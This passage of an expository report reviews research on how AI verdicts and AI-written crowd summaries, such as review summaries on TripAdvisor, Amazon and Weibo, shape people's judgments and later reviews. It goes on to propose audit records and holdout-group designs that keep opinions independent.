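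Lu and colleagues used these choices to estimate the weights given earlier. One AI verdict counted about half as much as a person's own impression and as much as 3.5 earlier judgments. The first figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.67, which puts the average person below the deference threshold.

These weights give a rough idea of when someone will abandon their own impression. If the AI agrees with the crowd, a lead of about four people is enough, compared with about nine in the group without AI. If the AI agrees with the person, it takes a lead of about eleven, which is more people than anyone in the experiment could have seen. An AI that can't make people abandon their own impressions by itself can therefore still start a cascade if a few early users agree with it.

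The average also does not show that a minority of people defer to the AI at once. About 20% of people gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression, and typically about 1.8 times as much. Another 46% gave it only about 0.3 times as much weight as their own impression, and the remaining 34% did not fit clearly into either group. In the sequences without AI, Lu and colleagues found no similar group who would drop their own impression because of one earlier judgment. Later users cannot tell which judgments came from people who deferred, so they may mistake a copy of the AI's judgment for an independent one.

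The experiment is a weak guide to settings where people know more. Participants' impressions were little better than guesses, and participants tended to be wrong about the same stories, which violates the model's assumption that private signals are independent. Agreement with the AI ranged from 12% to 100% depending on the story, and about a third of sequences settled against the AI whether or not it was right.

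People who know more than the AI have less reason to follow it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs of AI influence on Metaculus, a forecasting site whose combined predictions were more accurate than those of the three AI models tested. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT, the site's predictions moved towards the AI models' predictions, but also towards the actual outcomes. After adjusting for the movement towards outcomes, Spiro found no clear sign of AI influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so a modest influence is still possible.

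A designer estimating the weight for a new assistant should look separately at cases where the report contradicts the user. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites evidence that people give their own signals too much weight only when those signals conflict with what others have done. An overall rate of agreement with the assistant would mix these cases with ones where the user already agreed.

### Showing the AI before or after a first judgment

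The AI's verdict carried as much weight as 6.1 earlier judgments when people saw it first, compared with 3.5 when they saw it later. Lu and colleagues conclude that an early verdict anchors people more strongly, but their fitted weights allow another explanation. The weight on the AI was nearly the same whether it came first (0.47) or later (0.42), while the weight on earlier people's judgments was 1.41 when the AI came first and 2.18 when it came later. If choices were equally erratic in the two groups, the verdict's relative weight rose mainly because people who saw the AI first paid less attention to one another.

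In the 2022 experiment, Lu and colleagues found that people who saw the verdict first were more likely to agree with it in their initial judgment, and more confident when they did. But timing made no clear difference to the accuracy of final judgments, either for individuals or for the majority. People who saw the verdict later and found that it contradicted them were more likely to switch than people who had already disagreed with it once, which roughly cancelled out the effect of seeing it first.

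A second experiment with 1,098 people gave the same result for accuracy. It also included people who could not see anyone else's judgments. When the AI's verdict came first, it had a smaller effect on them than on people who could see others' judgments, as expected if some of the AI's influence reaches people through earlier users who followed it.

Even if the final choices are equally accurate, showing the AI's verdict after people have answered gives the designer a record of first judgments that the AI did not influence. This is one reason to consider hiding a crowd report until then.

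### When only some people use the AI

In Lu and colleagues' model, everyone sees the AI's statement and knows that everyone else has seen it. Chatbot users, however, don't know who else has asked. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) models this case. Some people receive only a shared AI signal, and the others each receive only an independent private signal. Everyone also sees earlier choices, but nobody can tell which came from AI users. A run of identical choices might reflect several independent opinions or one AI signal repeated several times, so rational people give it less weight than they would in an ordinary cascade.

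If the AI is less accurate than private signals, AI users start following the crowd sooner than others, and nobody ever learns what the AI signal was. When undecided people follow their own signal, any use of such an AI makes a wrong cascade more likely. When they toss a coin instead, a wrong cascade becomes less likely if a small share of people use the AI, because people are more cautious about copying and the record of choices reflects more private signals. If more than half of people use it, a wrong cascade is more likely than without AI.

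A very accurate AI can instead reverse a run of identical choices. Suppose a long run of people have chosen A, and then an AI user whose signal favours B chooses B. Someone with an ordinary private signal would not have gone against the run, so the choice reveals the AI's signal. If the AI is accurate enough, everyone then follows that signal. The chance of a wrong cascade equals the AI's error rate, whether 10% or 90% of people use it. The share of users affects only how soon everyone starts following the AI's signal. For this to happen when private signals are 70% accurate, the AI has to be more than 84.5% accurate, which is also the threshold at which deferring to it becomes worthwhile in Lu and colleagues' model.

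When an AI's accuracy is between 70% and 84.5%, improving it can make a wrong cascade more likely. Overturning a known AI signal takes a whole number of independent choices against it. A tiny improvement in the AI can raise that number by one, so the crowd corrects fewer of the AI's mistakes even though the AI makes almost as many as before. When 10% of people use the AI, the chance of a wrong cascade jumps twice, by 2.9 and then by 3.8 percentage points. The AI has to become 4.7 points more accurate to undo the first jump and 3.8 points more accurate to undo the second.

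These jumps are small and would probably be smoother if private signals varied in strength. Wang also assumes that people know how accurate the AI is and how many others use it. Few users of a real assistant know these things. Without that knowledge, they cannot discount a run of choices correctly, and the protection from their caution may disappear.

### Different AI signals for different users

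Lu and colleagues simulated two ways to stop one AI mistake from spreading to everyone. The first is to give each user a separate AI prediction, with errors independent of the others. Even a user who copies the AI then adds new evidence to the record, because nobody else has seen that prediction. In the simulated groups of 60, 60% of people gave the AI too little weight and 40% gave it too much. With an AI that was right 85% of the time, separate predictions raised the crowd's accuracy from 85% to 99%. With one that was right 60% of the time, accuracy rose from 77% to 88%.

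Real AI systems make correlated errors. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 questions whose outcomes were known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, averaging the three models' forecasts reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones would. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, since an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

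The problem is easier to see on questions with definite answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

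Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, but that accurate models also tended to make similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models judging other models' answers were about as correlated when they came from different providers as when they came from the same one.

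An assistant that reports crowd opinion could also vary the signal by summarising a different random sample of reviews for each user. Sampling error would then vary from user to user, but any bias in who writes reviews would still affect every summary.

The second remedy that Lu and colleagues simulated is to call in an expert when a cascade is slow to form. Private signals tend to contradict a wrong AI statement, so the crowd takes slightly longer to settle when the AI is wrong. With q at 0.7 and people treating the AI as weak evidence, copying starts on average with person 2.6 when the AI is right and person 3.2 when it is wrong. If people defer to the AI, copying starts immediately, so there is no delay to notice. In the mixed groups with the more accurate AI, the simulation called the expert in only 13% of sequences. Although the simulated expert was never wrong, this raised the share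 of wrong AI statements that the crowd corrected only from 19% to 31%.

Another option is to have people make their own judgments without seeing the AI's answer, then combine the two. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that this gave more accurate results than showing people the AI's advice. Its model has an exception that matches the table above: if the AI is much more accurate than the people, those who readily accept its advice can do better than the combined judgment, even if they can hardly tell good advice from bad. Combining judgments works for a festival organiser who needs one attendance estimate, but it is less useful to a diner who wants an answer now.

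### Algorithm or crowd as the messenger

Users of a crowd report might respond to the AI that delivers it or to the people it describes.

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, directly compared the influence of advice from an algorithm and from a crowd. In three online experiments, about 1,500 participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, received a suggested number and could then revise their estimate. The researchers attributed the suggestion either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 other people, and kept the quality of the advice the same.

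People gave more weight to advice when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a crowd. In the first experiment, they moved about 11 percentage points further towards the algorithm's advice on easy questions, and the gap was almost 4 points wider on hard ones. In the second, where each person received advice from both sources, the difference appeared only on hard questions. In the third, half of the suggestions were double the true number. Bad advice reduced people's reliance by about 11 points if it came from the crowd and by more than 14 if it came from the algorithm.

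An assistant that reports what most people think combines an algorithm's advice with a crowd's, and Bogert and colleagues did not test that combination. Their task also favoured algorithms, since counting people has a right answer and a count that is double the true number looks wrong. They cite earlier work in which people preferred human advice about how funny a joke would be. Choosing a restaurant is partly a matter of taste, so an algorithm may have less of an advantage there. When people do trust an algorithm's report about restaurants, they have no obvious way to notice that it is wrong.

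People can also like an AI's advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. Satisfaction scores are therefore poor evidence of whether an assistant influences choices.

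Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead, because people may change their answers for many reasons when asked twice. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of cases after reading its answer, but in another 19.3% their beliefs moved away from the AI's position. A designer who counts only the switches towards the AI could therefore overstate its influence.

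### Advice and observed choices

An assistant can report what people chose or tell the user what to choose, and people respond differently to the two even if the evidence is the same. Çelen, Kariv and Schotter (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning*, put people in groups of eight. Each person received a private number between −10 and 10 and had to guess whether the sum of the eight numbers was positive or negative. Before seeing their own number, some people saw the previous person's guess, while others received that person's advice about what to guess. They then set a cutoff for their number that would determine their guess. Advisers earned a bonus if the next person was right.

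People were more likely to follow the previous person's advice than that person's observed guess, although in theory the two carry the same information, because the best advice is to do what the adviser did. They set a cutoff that leaned towards the advice 74.1% of the time and against it 16.8% of the time. With an observed guess, the figures were 44.2% and 39.2%. Those who did go along with the previous person leaned just as far whether they had received advice or seen a guess.

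People may have followed advice more than observed guesses because advisers had seen their private numbers before giving advice, while the guesses came from cutoffs set before people saw their numbers. Çelen and colleagues tested this by running another version in which people saw their number before guessing. People still followed advice more.

Participants who received advice earned more, because people who saw only others' guesses copied them too little. An assistant that turns "60 of 100 people chose A" into "go to A" could help individual users in the same way. It could also push more of them over the deference threshold without adding evidence, so later users would learn less from their choices.

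### Panels of AI advisers

Unanimous advice is especially hard to resist. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people in Japan make 50 predictions each about strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters wanted to meet again. Participants made a first prediction, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, then gave a final answer. Each adviser was right 70% of the time.

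People answered more accurately with three advisers than with one in the income and dating tasks. In the income task, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five advisers did not improve accuracy further. People relied on the AI more when the panel agreed, but not consistently more when the panel was larger. In the income task with three advisers, people whose first answer differed from the majority's switched to it 84% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 44% when one adviser dissented. When the majority was wrong, people whose first answer was correct kept it 21% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 60% when one adviser dissented. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

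Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign unanimity at random. The advisers agreed unanimously more often in some cases than in others, so part of the difference may come from the cases themselves. The advisers had also all learned from the same 500 examples, so their agreement was weaker evidence than three independent opinions would have been. Some dissent helped, but when a panel of five split three to two, participants were no more accurate after reading the advice than before. A crowd report that leaves out a small minority may therefore both exaggerate the majority's lead and remove the single dissenting opinion that helps people keep a correct answer.

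### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have had an AI assistant report people's choices to later participants who saw only that report. Several studies include parts of this design. In the 2022 experiment by Lu and colleagues, later participants saw every earlier judgment directly, and the AI added its own verdict.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studies the relevant feedback loop, in which earlier recommendations become popularity counts that later choosers see, but all of the choosers are AI agents. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) follows people who learn from one another over several generations, with an AI as one of the original demonstrators. The AI shows how to solve a problem but does not report what others chose. *Lost Before Translation* studies AI systems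 that summarise and relay text to other AI systems. Hedges, quotations and attributions, which could help a reader judge how many independent opinions lie behind a summary, tend to disappear along the way.

The existing experiments do not show whether people would give a crowd report more or less weight than participants in the news experiment gave the AI verdict. The algorithm label, advice-like wording and apparent unanimity could increase that weight. But participants in the news experiment gave each earlier person's judgment only about a seventh of the weight they gave their own impression, and they might discount a summary of such judgments too. A designer can use the measured weights as a starting guess, but has to measure how people respond to the actual report.

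## Checking whose opinions the report counts

Suppose an assistant reads 65 reviews of a hotel and tells a traveller that most guests liked it. This statement should carry more weight if the reviews contain more independent opinions. They contain 65 independent opinions if the guests all wrote without reading one another's views, and fewer if some guests repeated what they had read, one seller paid for several of the reviews, or an earlier summary influenced the writers.

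A standard formula estimates how many independent reviews a set of correlated reviews is equivalent to. Call the gap between a review and the typical guest's experience its error. If the errors of n reviews have an average correlation of ρ, the average of the reviews is about as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is only 0.05, 65 reviews are equivalent to about 15 independent ones, and 1,000 reviews to fewer than 20. Auditors rarely know ρ, but they can look for what raises it.

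### Who writes

The people who write reviews may also differ from the people who don't. Suppose 800 of a hotel's 1,000 guests leave satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied guests and 10% of the dissatisfied ones write a review, the hotel receives 16 good reviews and 20 bad ones. Most reviewers were dissatisfied, but it would be false to say that most guests were. Collecting more reviews in the same way would only make the false statement look better supported.

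Ratings on Trustpilot, a site where customers review businesses, can depend heavily on how reviews are collected. Trustpilot marks a review as verified when it can link the review to a confirmed transaction or experience. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, analysed 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024, about 60% of them verified. Within the same company, unverified reviews averaged about one star lower, and their share of one-star ratings was 26 percentage points higher. Unhappy customers may care more about anonymity, and businesses may encourage satisfied customers to leave verified reviews. With that gap, a company that raised its share of verified reviews from 60% to 90% would gain about 0.3 stars even if no customer changed their mind.

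### Which reviews reach the summary

A summary may use only a fraction of what people wrote. Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, publishes AI summaries of the discussion under trending hashtags. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) compared 2,421 of these summaries with the posts behind them. The average hashtag had 266 posts over a week, and the average summary drew on about nine. Some of the 266 posts may have appeared after the summary, so the AI may have had fewer to choose from.

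The summaries were also much more positive than the posts. On a sentiment scale running roughly from −2 to 2, all posts averaged 0.39, the selected posts 0.45 and the summaries 1.04. The choice of posts accounted for only about a tenth of the difference. The rest arose when the AI summarized them, so a larger or fairer sample would have left most of the bias in place.

Hotel summaries show a similar pattern. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries with 96,630 customer reviews for 905 hotels in US cities. On a scale from −1 to 1, the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, where an inaccurate summary can do the most harm.

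Part of that gap may come from the measure. The software adds up scores for positive and negative words and compresses the total to between −1 and 1. A long text can therefore score close to 1 even if it contains a fair amount of criticism. A more direct check is to count how many reviewers complained about a particular problem, such as noise, and see whether the summary mentions it.

The AI's selection may also affect which reviews people notice. *When AI Selects Reviews* (Lim, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that TripAdvisor reviews chosen for the AI summary had more helpful votes. The summary may have brought those reviews more readers, or the AI may have picked reviews that readers already liked. If the summary did bring them more readers, a system that used helpful votes to choose reviews for its next summary could keep choosing the same ones.

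### What happened when TripAdvisor added summaries

Once a site publishes a summary, later guests can read it before they write. *The Effect of Review Summary* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened after TripAdvisor began putting AI summaries at the top of some hotels' review pages in November 2023. It compared TripAdvisor reviews of 619 hotels in California, New York and Texas that had received a summary with reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, which had no such summaries. The comparison covered the three months before and after the launch. If a hotel had improved its service, its reviews should have improved on both sites, so a change on TripAdvisor alone is more likely to be due to the summary.

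Relative to Expedia, the number of reviews per month fell by about 18% and the average rating rose by 0.056 stars. Reviews also became about 4% shorter, although the evidence for this was weaker. The number of reviews fell by 22% where the summary drew on many earlier reviews and by 13% where it drew on few. Cheng and colleagues suggest that some guests stopped writing reviews because the summary made another one seem unnecessary.

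Later reviews also became slightly more like the summary in topic, tone, length and reading difficulty. Topic similarity rose by 0.007 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Cheng and colleagues attribute the imitation mainly to inexperienced reviewers, because the increase was statistically significant only for them. But the increases for inexperienced and experienced reviewers were 0.006 and 0.005, a difference too small to show that experience matters.

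Ratings may have risen partly because some unhappy guests stopped writing reviews. The share of strongly negative reviews fell by 1.2 percentage points overall and by 2.1 points at hotels with fewer than four stars. If a strongly negative review gives about three stars fewer than other reviews, the 1.2-point fall would raise the average by 0.036 stars, about two-thirds of the observed rise.

However, unhappy guests cannot account for most of the missing reviews. Suppose a hotel would have received 100 reviews a month, 15 of them strongly negative. If the number of reviews fell by 18% and the strongly negative share fell by 1.2 percentage points, the hotel would receive 82 reviews, about 11 of them strongly negative. It would lose about 4 strongly negative reviews and 14 others. Cheng and colleagues say the decline came primarily from strongly negative reviews, but their estimates fit better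 with a general decline that was somewhat steeper among unhappy guests.

There may also have been fewer unhappy guests. In a second paper about the same launch, *"Word-of-AI" and Matching Quality*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue that the summaries helped travellers choose hotels that suited them. As evidence, they report that ratings became less spread out and hotels' performance improved. They also report that reviewers did not imitate the summary, which contradicts their other paper.

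The difference between these explanations matters a great deal to a designer. The higher ratings are deserved if guests are choosing better, but if unhappy guests have stopped posting ratings, the record lacks the evidence most likely to correct a mistake. In the ratings experiment described earlier, bad ratings should have stopped people from continuing to buy a bad product.

A private survey of all guests could show whether guests were choosing better or unhappy guests had merely stopped writing reviews, which public ratings alone can't show. Average satisfaction would rise in the first case and stay the same in the second. Booking dates would also help, because a summary cannot have improved the choice of someone who booked before it appeared.

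### Results from other sites

AI summaries can increase the number of later reviews rather than reduce it. In *Amplifying or Muting?*, Sun and Tong (2026) found a significant increase for women's sweaters on Amazon, but no significant effect on ratings. When a product's reviews contained controversial information, the summaries increased the number of reviews more, and their effect on ratings was more negative.

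Cheng and colleagues compared each hotel with itself on another site, while Sun and Tong matched sweaters with similar ones, so unmeasured differences between products are a bigger concern in the Amazon study. Still, its result is a reason not to treat the 18% fall as a general rule.

Higher sales could explain some of the difference. *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com in which AI summaries increased the share of users who made a purchase. If a summary brings in 30% more buyers and each is 10% less likely to write a review, the number of reviews still rises by 17%. An auditor should therefore look at reviews per purchase as well as the total number of reviews.

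The summaries on Trip.com also led users to read fewer detailed reviews and look at more hotels. Looking at more hotels could spread bookings more widely. But users who skip the detailed reviews miss the reasons and dissent that the summary leaves out, and they get more of their information from the same summary that other users read.

The evidence on imitation is mixed too. In *AI Summaries and Online Review Contributions*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that reviewers on two Chinese travel platforms tried to set themselves apart from the summary. After text summaries appeared, a larger share of reviews combined text with photos, and text-only reviews contained more new material. Liu and Zhang cite one study of shopping sites in which AI summaries narrowed the range of topics in later reviews, and another in which they made later reviews richer.

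New material may be influenced by earlier summaries. If a summary praises a hotel's breakfast, the next guests may write about the gym because the breakfast seems already covered. A later summary could then present the gym as what guests care about most, even though their opinions of the hotel have not changed. An auditor who looked only for reviews that resembled the summary would miss this influence.

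Liu and Zhang found that summaries on Weibo had no significant effect on the sentiment of later posts. They compared hashtags that had summaries with hashtags that didn't, before and after each hashtag's last appearance on the site's trending list. Based on their estimates, positive summaries probably didn't raise sentiment by more than about 0.04 points on the sentiment scale. But users had to scroll down to a folded summary and click on it to read the full text, so many may never have seen it. An assistant that opens with the summary could have a larger effect.

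### Fake reviews

One seller can be behind dozens of fake reviews. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) modelled shoppers' behaviour on Amazon and found that fake reviews leave consumers worse off and move sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, participants in the research repeatedly fell for products with fake reviews and suspected honest products of having them.

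AI summaries can give fake reviews more influence than they have on an average rating. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) explains how this could happen on Amazon. Amazon's system first finds keywords that many reviews mention. It then classifies each mention as positive or negative, and a small language model turns the results into a paragraph. A review that mentions none of the keywords has no influence on the summary, although it still counts towards the average rating.

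Fake reviewers tend to praise general merits, so their reviews resemble one another, while genuine buyers describe a wider range of experiences. Suppose a product has 20 fake reviews that all call it easy to use, and 80 genuine ones spread evenly over 20 topics, including ease of use. Ease of use gets 24 mentions and every other topic gets four. Fake reviews make up 20% of all reviews but 83% of the mentions of ease of use. A complaint from four buyers that the handle broke may be too rare to appear in the summary.

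Zhai and Ching tested this explanation by comparing products that were more and less likely to have fake reviews. They used three indicators: whether Amazon itself was the seller, since it almost never manipulates reviews; a review-checking site's credibility grades; and fake reviews identified by earlier researchers. Fake reviews were longer, more positive and more alike than genuine ones. Products more likely to have fake reviews also had AI summaries that were more positive than their average ratings would suggest. These patterns disappeared among expensive products, for which fake reviews cost more because sellers usually refund the reviewer's purchase.

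After Amazon introduced the summaries in August 2023, products sold by Amazon fell by about 10% in the sales rankings, while products more likely to have fake reviews rose by about 20%. These sales results are harder to interpret than the findings about the text, because other changes at Amazon could have favoured outside sellers at the same time.

Zhai and Ching warn that improving the current method could make the problem worse, because a system that is better at finding common themes would pick up more of what fake reviews share. A designer could count near-identical reviews as one before looking for themes, but that would also discount genuine agreement, since many buyers may describe a broken handle in the same words. Purchase records and account histories would help to distinguish genuine reviews from fake ones.

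Fake reviews can also make a business look worse. Lerman and colleagues examined Trustpilot reviews from the week before and the week after ten dates on which OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices. They expected cheaper or better AI to affect unverified reviews more than verified ones. After these dates, unverified ratings fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones, and the share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points. New models accounted for most of the effect. The researchers suggest that some firms were using AI to attack competitors.

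The evidence for such attacks is indirect. Genuine customers may have used the new models to write complaints, and the study found no significant increase in how similar the reviews were to one another. Trustpilot also removes about 6% of reviews as fake, and it may be better at catching the flattering ones. The estimates also cover only the reviews Trustpilot didn't remove, and only changes around the ten dates, so they don't measure how common AI-written fakes are overall. An auditor should look for both flattering and hostile fakes.

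### Whether readers discount repeated opinions

*Redundancy neglect*, described earlier, is the mistake of counting copied opinions as independent evidence. Copied opinions in a crowd report would do less harm if readers avoided this mistake.

Yousif, Aboody and Keil tested whether people avoid counting one source several times in *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019). Participants read several sources that agreed. They were about as confident in the conclusion when all the sources relied on a single original source as when each relied on a different one. This was true even of people who had just said that agreement between independent sources was more believable.

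In *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2022), Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes argued that participants in earlier studies may not have been sure the original sources were independent. When the experimenters made the independence clear, people had more confidence in agreement from several sources than in agreement from one.

Enke and Zimmermann studied the same problem using numerical estimates in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Many participants counted repeated information twice, but others corrected for it. Most had the mathematical skill to get the right answer, and drawing their attention to the underlying independent signals changed their estimates substantially.

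In *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence* (2021), Angrisani and colleagues asked people to take turns estimating the value of a good after seeing a private signal and everyone's earlier estimates. People's overconfidence in their own signals explained the results better than redundancy neglect did. But someone who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar hotel may have hardly any private signal to be overconfident about, so the finding may offer little reassurance in that case.

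Giving each opinion little weight is not enough to protect readers either. In the news experiment by Lu and colleagues, a lead of about nine opinions still outweighed a person's own impression, and a crowd report can show a lead of several hundred. The right discount depends on how many of those people were copying others, which only the assistant's operator can find out.

### Records an auditor should ask for

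Most of these checks require records that the public cannot see. Some of these records are impossible to reconstruct later, so the operator has to start keeping them before the first report appears.

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Number of customers, and a private survey that includes people who didn't write reviews | Whether reviewers are typical, and whether unhappy customers have stopped writing |
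| How each review arrived: invited or unprompted, verified or unverified | Whether a change in the average reflects a change in who was asked |
| The reviews behind each summary, and the rule for choosing them | How many opinions the summary used and which it left out |
| Every past version of the summary, with its dates | Whether later reviews moved towards the summary or avoided its topics |
| Whether each reviewer had seen a summary before choosing and before writing, and which version | How many choices and reviews the assistant could not have influenced |
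| Purchases, and reviews per purchase | Whether more reviews mean more willing reviewers or just more buyers |
| Groups of near-identical reviews, linked accounts, and reviews removed as fake | How many reviews may come from one source, and whether the summary still relies on removed ones |

The most important record for detecting cascades is the record of who had seen a summary. It should show whether people had seen one when they made their choice, as well as when they wrote their review, because a guest who booked a hotel because of a summary may have ignored private evidence that favoured another. If every user would otherwise see the summary, the operator needs to withhold it from a holdout group, or the record will contain no uninfluenced choices.

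With these records, an auditor can check the claim that most guests liked the hotel. Suppose 50 of its 65 reviews (77%) are favourable, but 10 of the 65 are near-identical and come from linked accounts, and another 25 are by guests who had seen an earlier summary. Of the remaining 30 reviews, 18 (60%) are favourable. With so few reviews, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, so these 30 do not establish that most guests liked the hotel. The 25 guests who had seen a summary did stay there, and their reviews may contain useful evidence about the rooms and service, but an auditor cannot count them as 25 independent opinions.

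## Deciding when people see the crowd's view

In the hotel example, an auditor could treat only 30 of 65 reviews as independent, mainly because 25 guests had already seen a summary. A designer can keep more opinions independent by controlling when people see the crowd report. The assistant could withhold the report entirely, show it only after the user has answered, hide it until enough people have answered alone, or hide it from a random group of users.

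The table compares these options for 1,000 people who choose in turn between two restaurants, each with a private signal that is right 70% of the time. It assumes that people know how the assistant produced its count and combine the count sensibly with their own signal.

| When people see the count | People who choose the better restaurant, on average | Independent answers in the record | Main cost |
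|---|---|---|---|
| Always, as a live count of every choice | 844 | About 3 | A few early choices decide everyone else's |
| Never | 700 | 1,000 | Nobody learns from anyone else |
| Only after giving their own answer | 997 | 1,000 | Everyone has to stop and answer |
| Only after 40 people have chosen alone | 985 | 40 | The first 40 get no help, and their answers go out of date |
| Always, except for a random tenth of users, whose choices alone make up the count | 946 | 100 | One user in ten gets no help |

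With the live count, nearly everyone ends up at the same restaurant, which may be the worse one, and the average doesn't show that risk.

Never showing the report makes sense when only the organiser needs the answer. A festival organiser can average 1,000 attendance estimates without showing anyone the result. But diners use an assistant to find out what other people think, so the other options suit them better.

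### Keeping a holdout group

A *holdout group* consists of people who do not see the crowd report, so their opinions stay independent of it. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 diners see a live count that has settled on the worse restaurant, A, and they all go there. The other 100 are the holdout group. They decide alone and split about 70 to 30 for B, but the pooled count is about 930 to 70 for A.

The assistant should base its report on the holdout group, because the other 900 choices are copies and a majority of 100 independent people is almost never wrong. Pooling everyone's choices hides the holdout group's evidence, even if the group is large. If everyone else chose A by copying others, the pooled count would favour B only if more than 71% of users were in the holdout group.

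Like the independent people in Wolitzky's example, the holdout group can help only if others know which choices the group made. An assistant that records who saw the report can tell people which choices those are.

The assistant has to choose the holdout group at random rather than use the people who never consult it, because many of them may be locals who know the restaurants well and want different things than visitors do.

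The holdout group also stops working if its members learn the crowd's view elsewhere, for example from a star rating on the same page or a queue outside the door. Once the share of members who copy the crowd passes the 29% threshold calculated earlier, the group supports the wrong restaurant too.

Once the count is reliable, nearly everyone who sees it chooses the better restaurant, while 30 of the 100 people in the holdout group, who decide alone, choose the worse one. The assistant can share this disadvantage among more people by drawing a new group for each question, and it can show members the report after they have chosen.

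A larger service can withhold the crowd's view from a smaller share of its users. In the model behind the table, the best share is about 9% if 1,000 people will choose and about 1% if 100,000 will. The group that doesn't see the crowd's view needs to be larger when people know less. A majority of 21 people is right 97% of the time if each person is right 70% of the time, but only 68% of the time if each is right 55% of the time.

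### Letting the first people choose alone

An assistant can instead have its earliest users choose alone and then show the result to everyone else. Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, calls such people "guinea pigs" and examines the strategy of making them decide early, both for a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and for a firm that wants to sell a product. On this view, firms run promotions partly to overcome the herd externality that Banerjee described.

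The number of people who decide before seeing the crowd's view matters, but a designer does not have to get it exactly right. With 1,000 diners and signals that are right 70% of the time, about 920 choose the better restaurant if the first 10 decide alone, 968 if the first 20 do, 985 if the first 40 do and 970 if the first 100 do. A designer who is unsure should wait longer, because waiting too long only leads some early diners to choose worse than they could have, while showing the crowd's view too soon risks misleading everyone who comes later.

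These figures assume the early answers are independent. If people's errors have an average correlation of just 0.05, 40 answers are equivalent to about 14 independent ones, by the formula from the hotel audit. Early users may also be unusual. If the first 40 diners all came from the restaurant owner's mailing list, hiding the count from them would not make their answers representative.

After the count becomes visible, the assistant must not add later choices to it as if they were independent. Keeping only the original 40 choices avoids this, but it leaves users with old information if the restaurant changes its chef. A small group of users who never see the count can supply new independent choices.

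### What one early vote can do

An experiment on a news discussion site shows why early opinions need protection. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave some new comments an artificial up-vote, gave others a down-vote and left the rest alone. The study covered 101,281 comments over five months. Because the assignment was random, comments that received an artificial up-vote were no better on average than the others.

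The next person to see a comment with a planted up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it, and the comment's final rating was 25% higher on average. Planted down-votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more down-votes, but also enough corrective up-votes to offset them.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the planted votes drew attention to comments and encouraged more people to vote. The team found little evidence that the planted votes attracted a different kind of voter, and concluded that changes of opinion explained at least part of the effect.

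The result may not apply equally to good and bad early reports about restaurants. Someone who sees an unfairly down-voted comment can read it and correct the vote in seconds, but a diner who sees an unfairly bad report will probably go elsewhere and never find out it was wrong. The site's users also tended to vote positively in general. Duncan Watts, who has run other experiments on social influence, suggested to MIT News that this could explain the asymmetry.

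Planted up-votes led to herding on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on comments about economics, IT, fun or general news. A waiting period that works for one kind of question therefore may not suit another.

Hiding scores until 20 people had voted would have kept the planted vote from influencing any of them, and the planted vote would have been one of 21 when the score appeared. The same reasoning supports delaying an AI summary of a hotel that has only one or two reviews.

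Metaculus, the forecasting site that Spiro studied, hides its combined community forecast for a period after a question opens. Otherwise, people could easily score well by copying that forecast, which is usually good. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, people who forecast more, and more accurately, win a larger share of a tournament's prize pool. Such a prize rewards a copied forecast as much as an independent one. A site could remove this incentive to copy by scoring only each person's last forecast before the community forecast became visible.

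### Asking people before showing them

Asking people for their answer before showing them the report gives the best result in the table, because everyone contributes a private signal and benefits from other people's. The assistant has to keep each person's answers from before and after they saw the report, and count only the first. If it replaces the first answer with the second, the record will again fill up with answers copied from other people.

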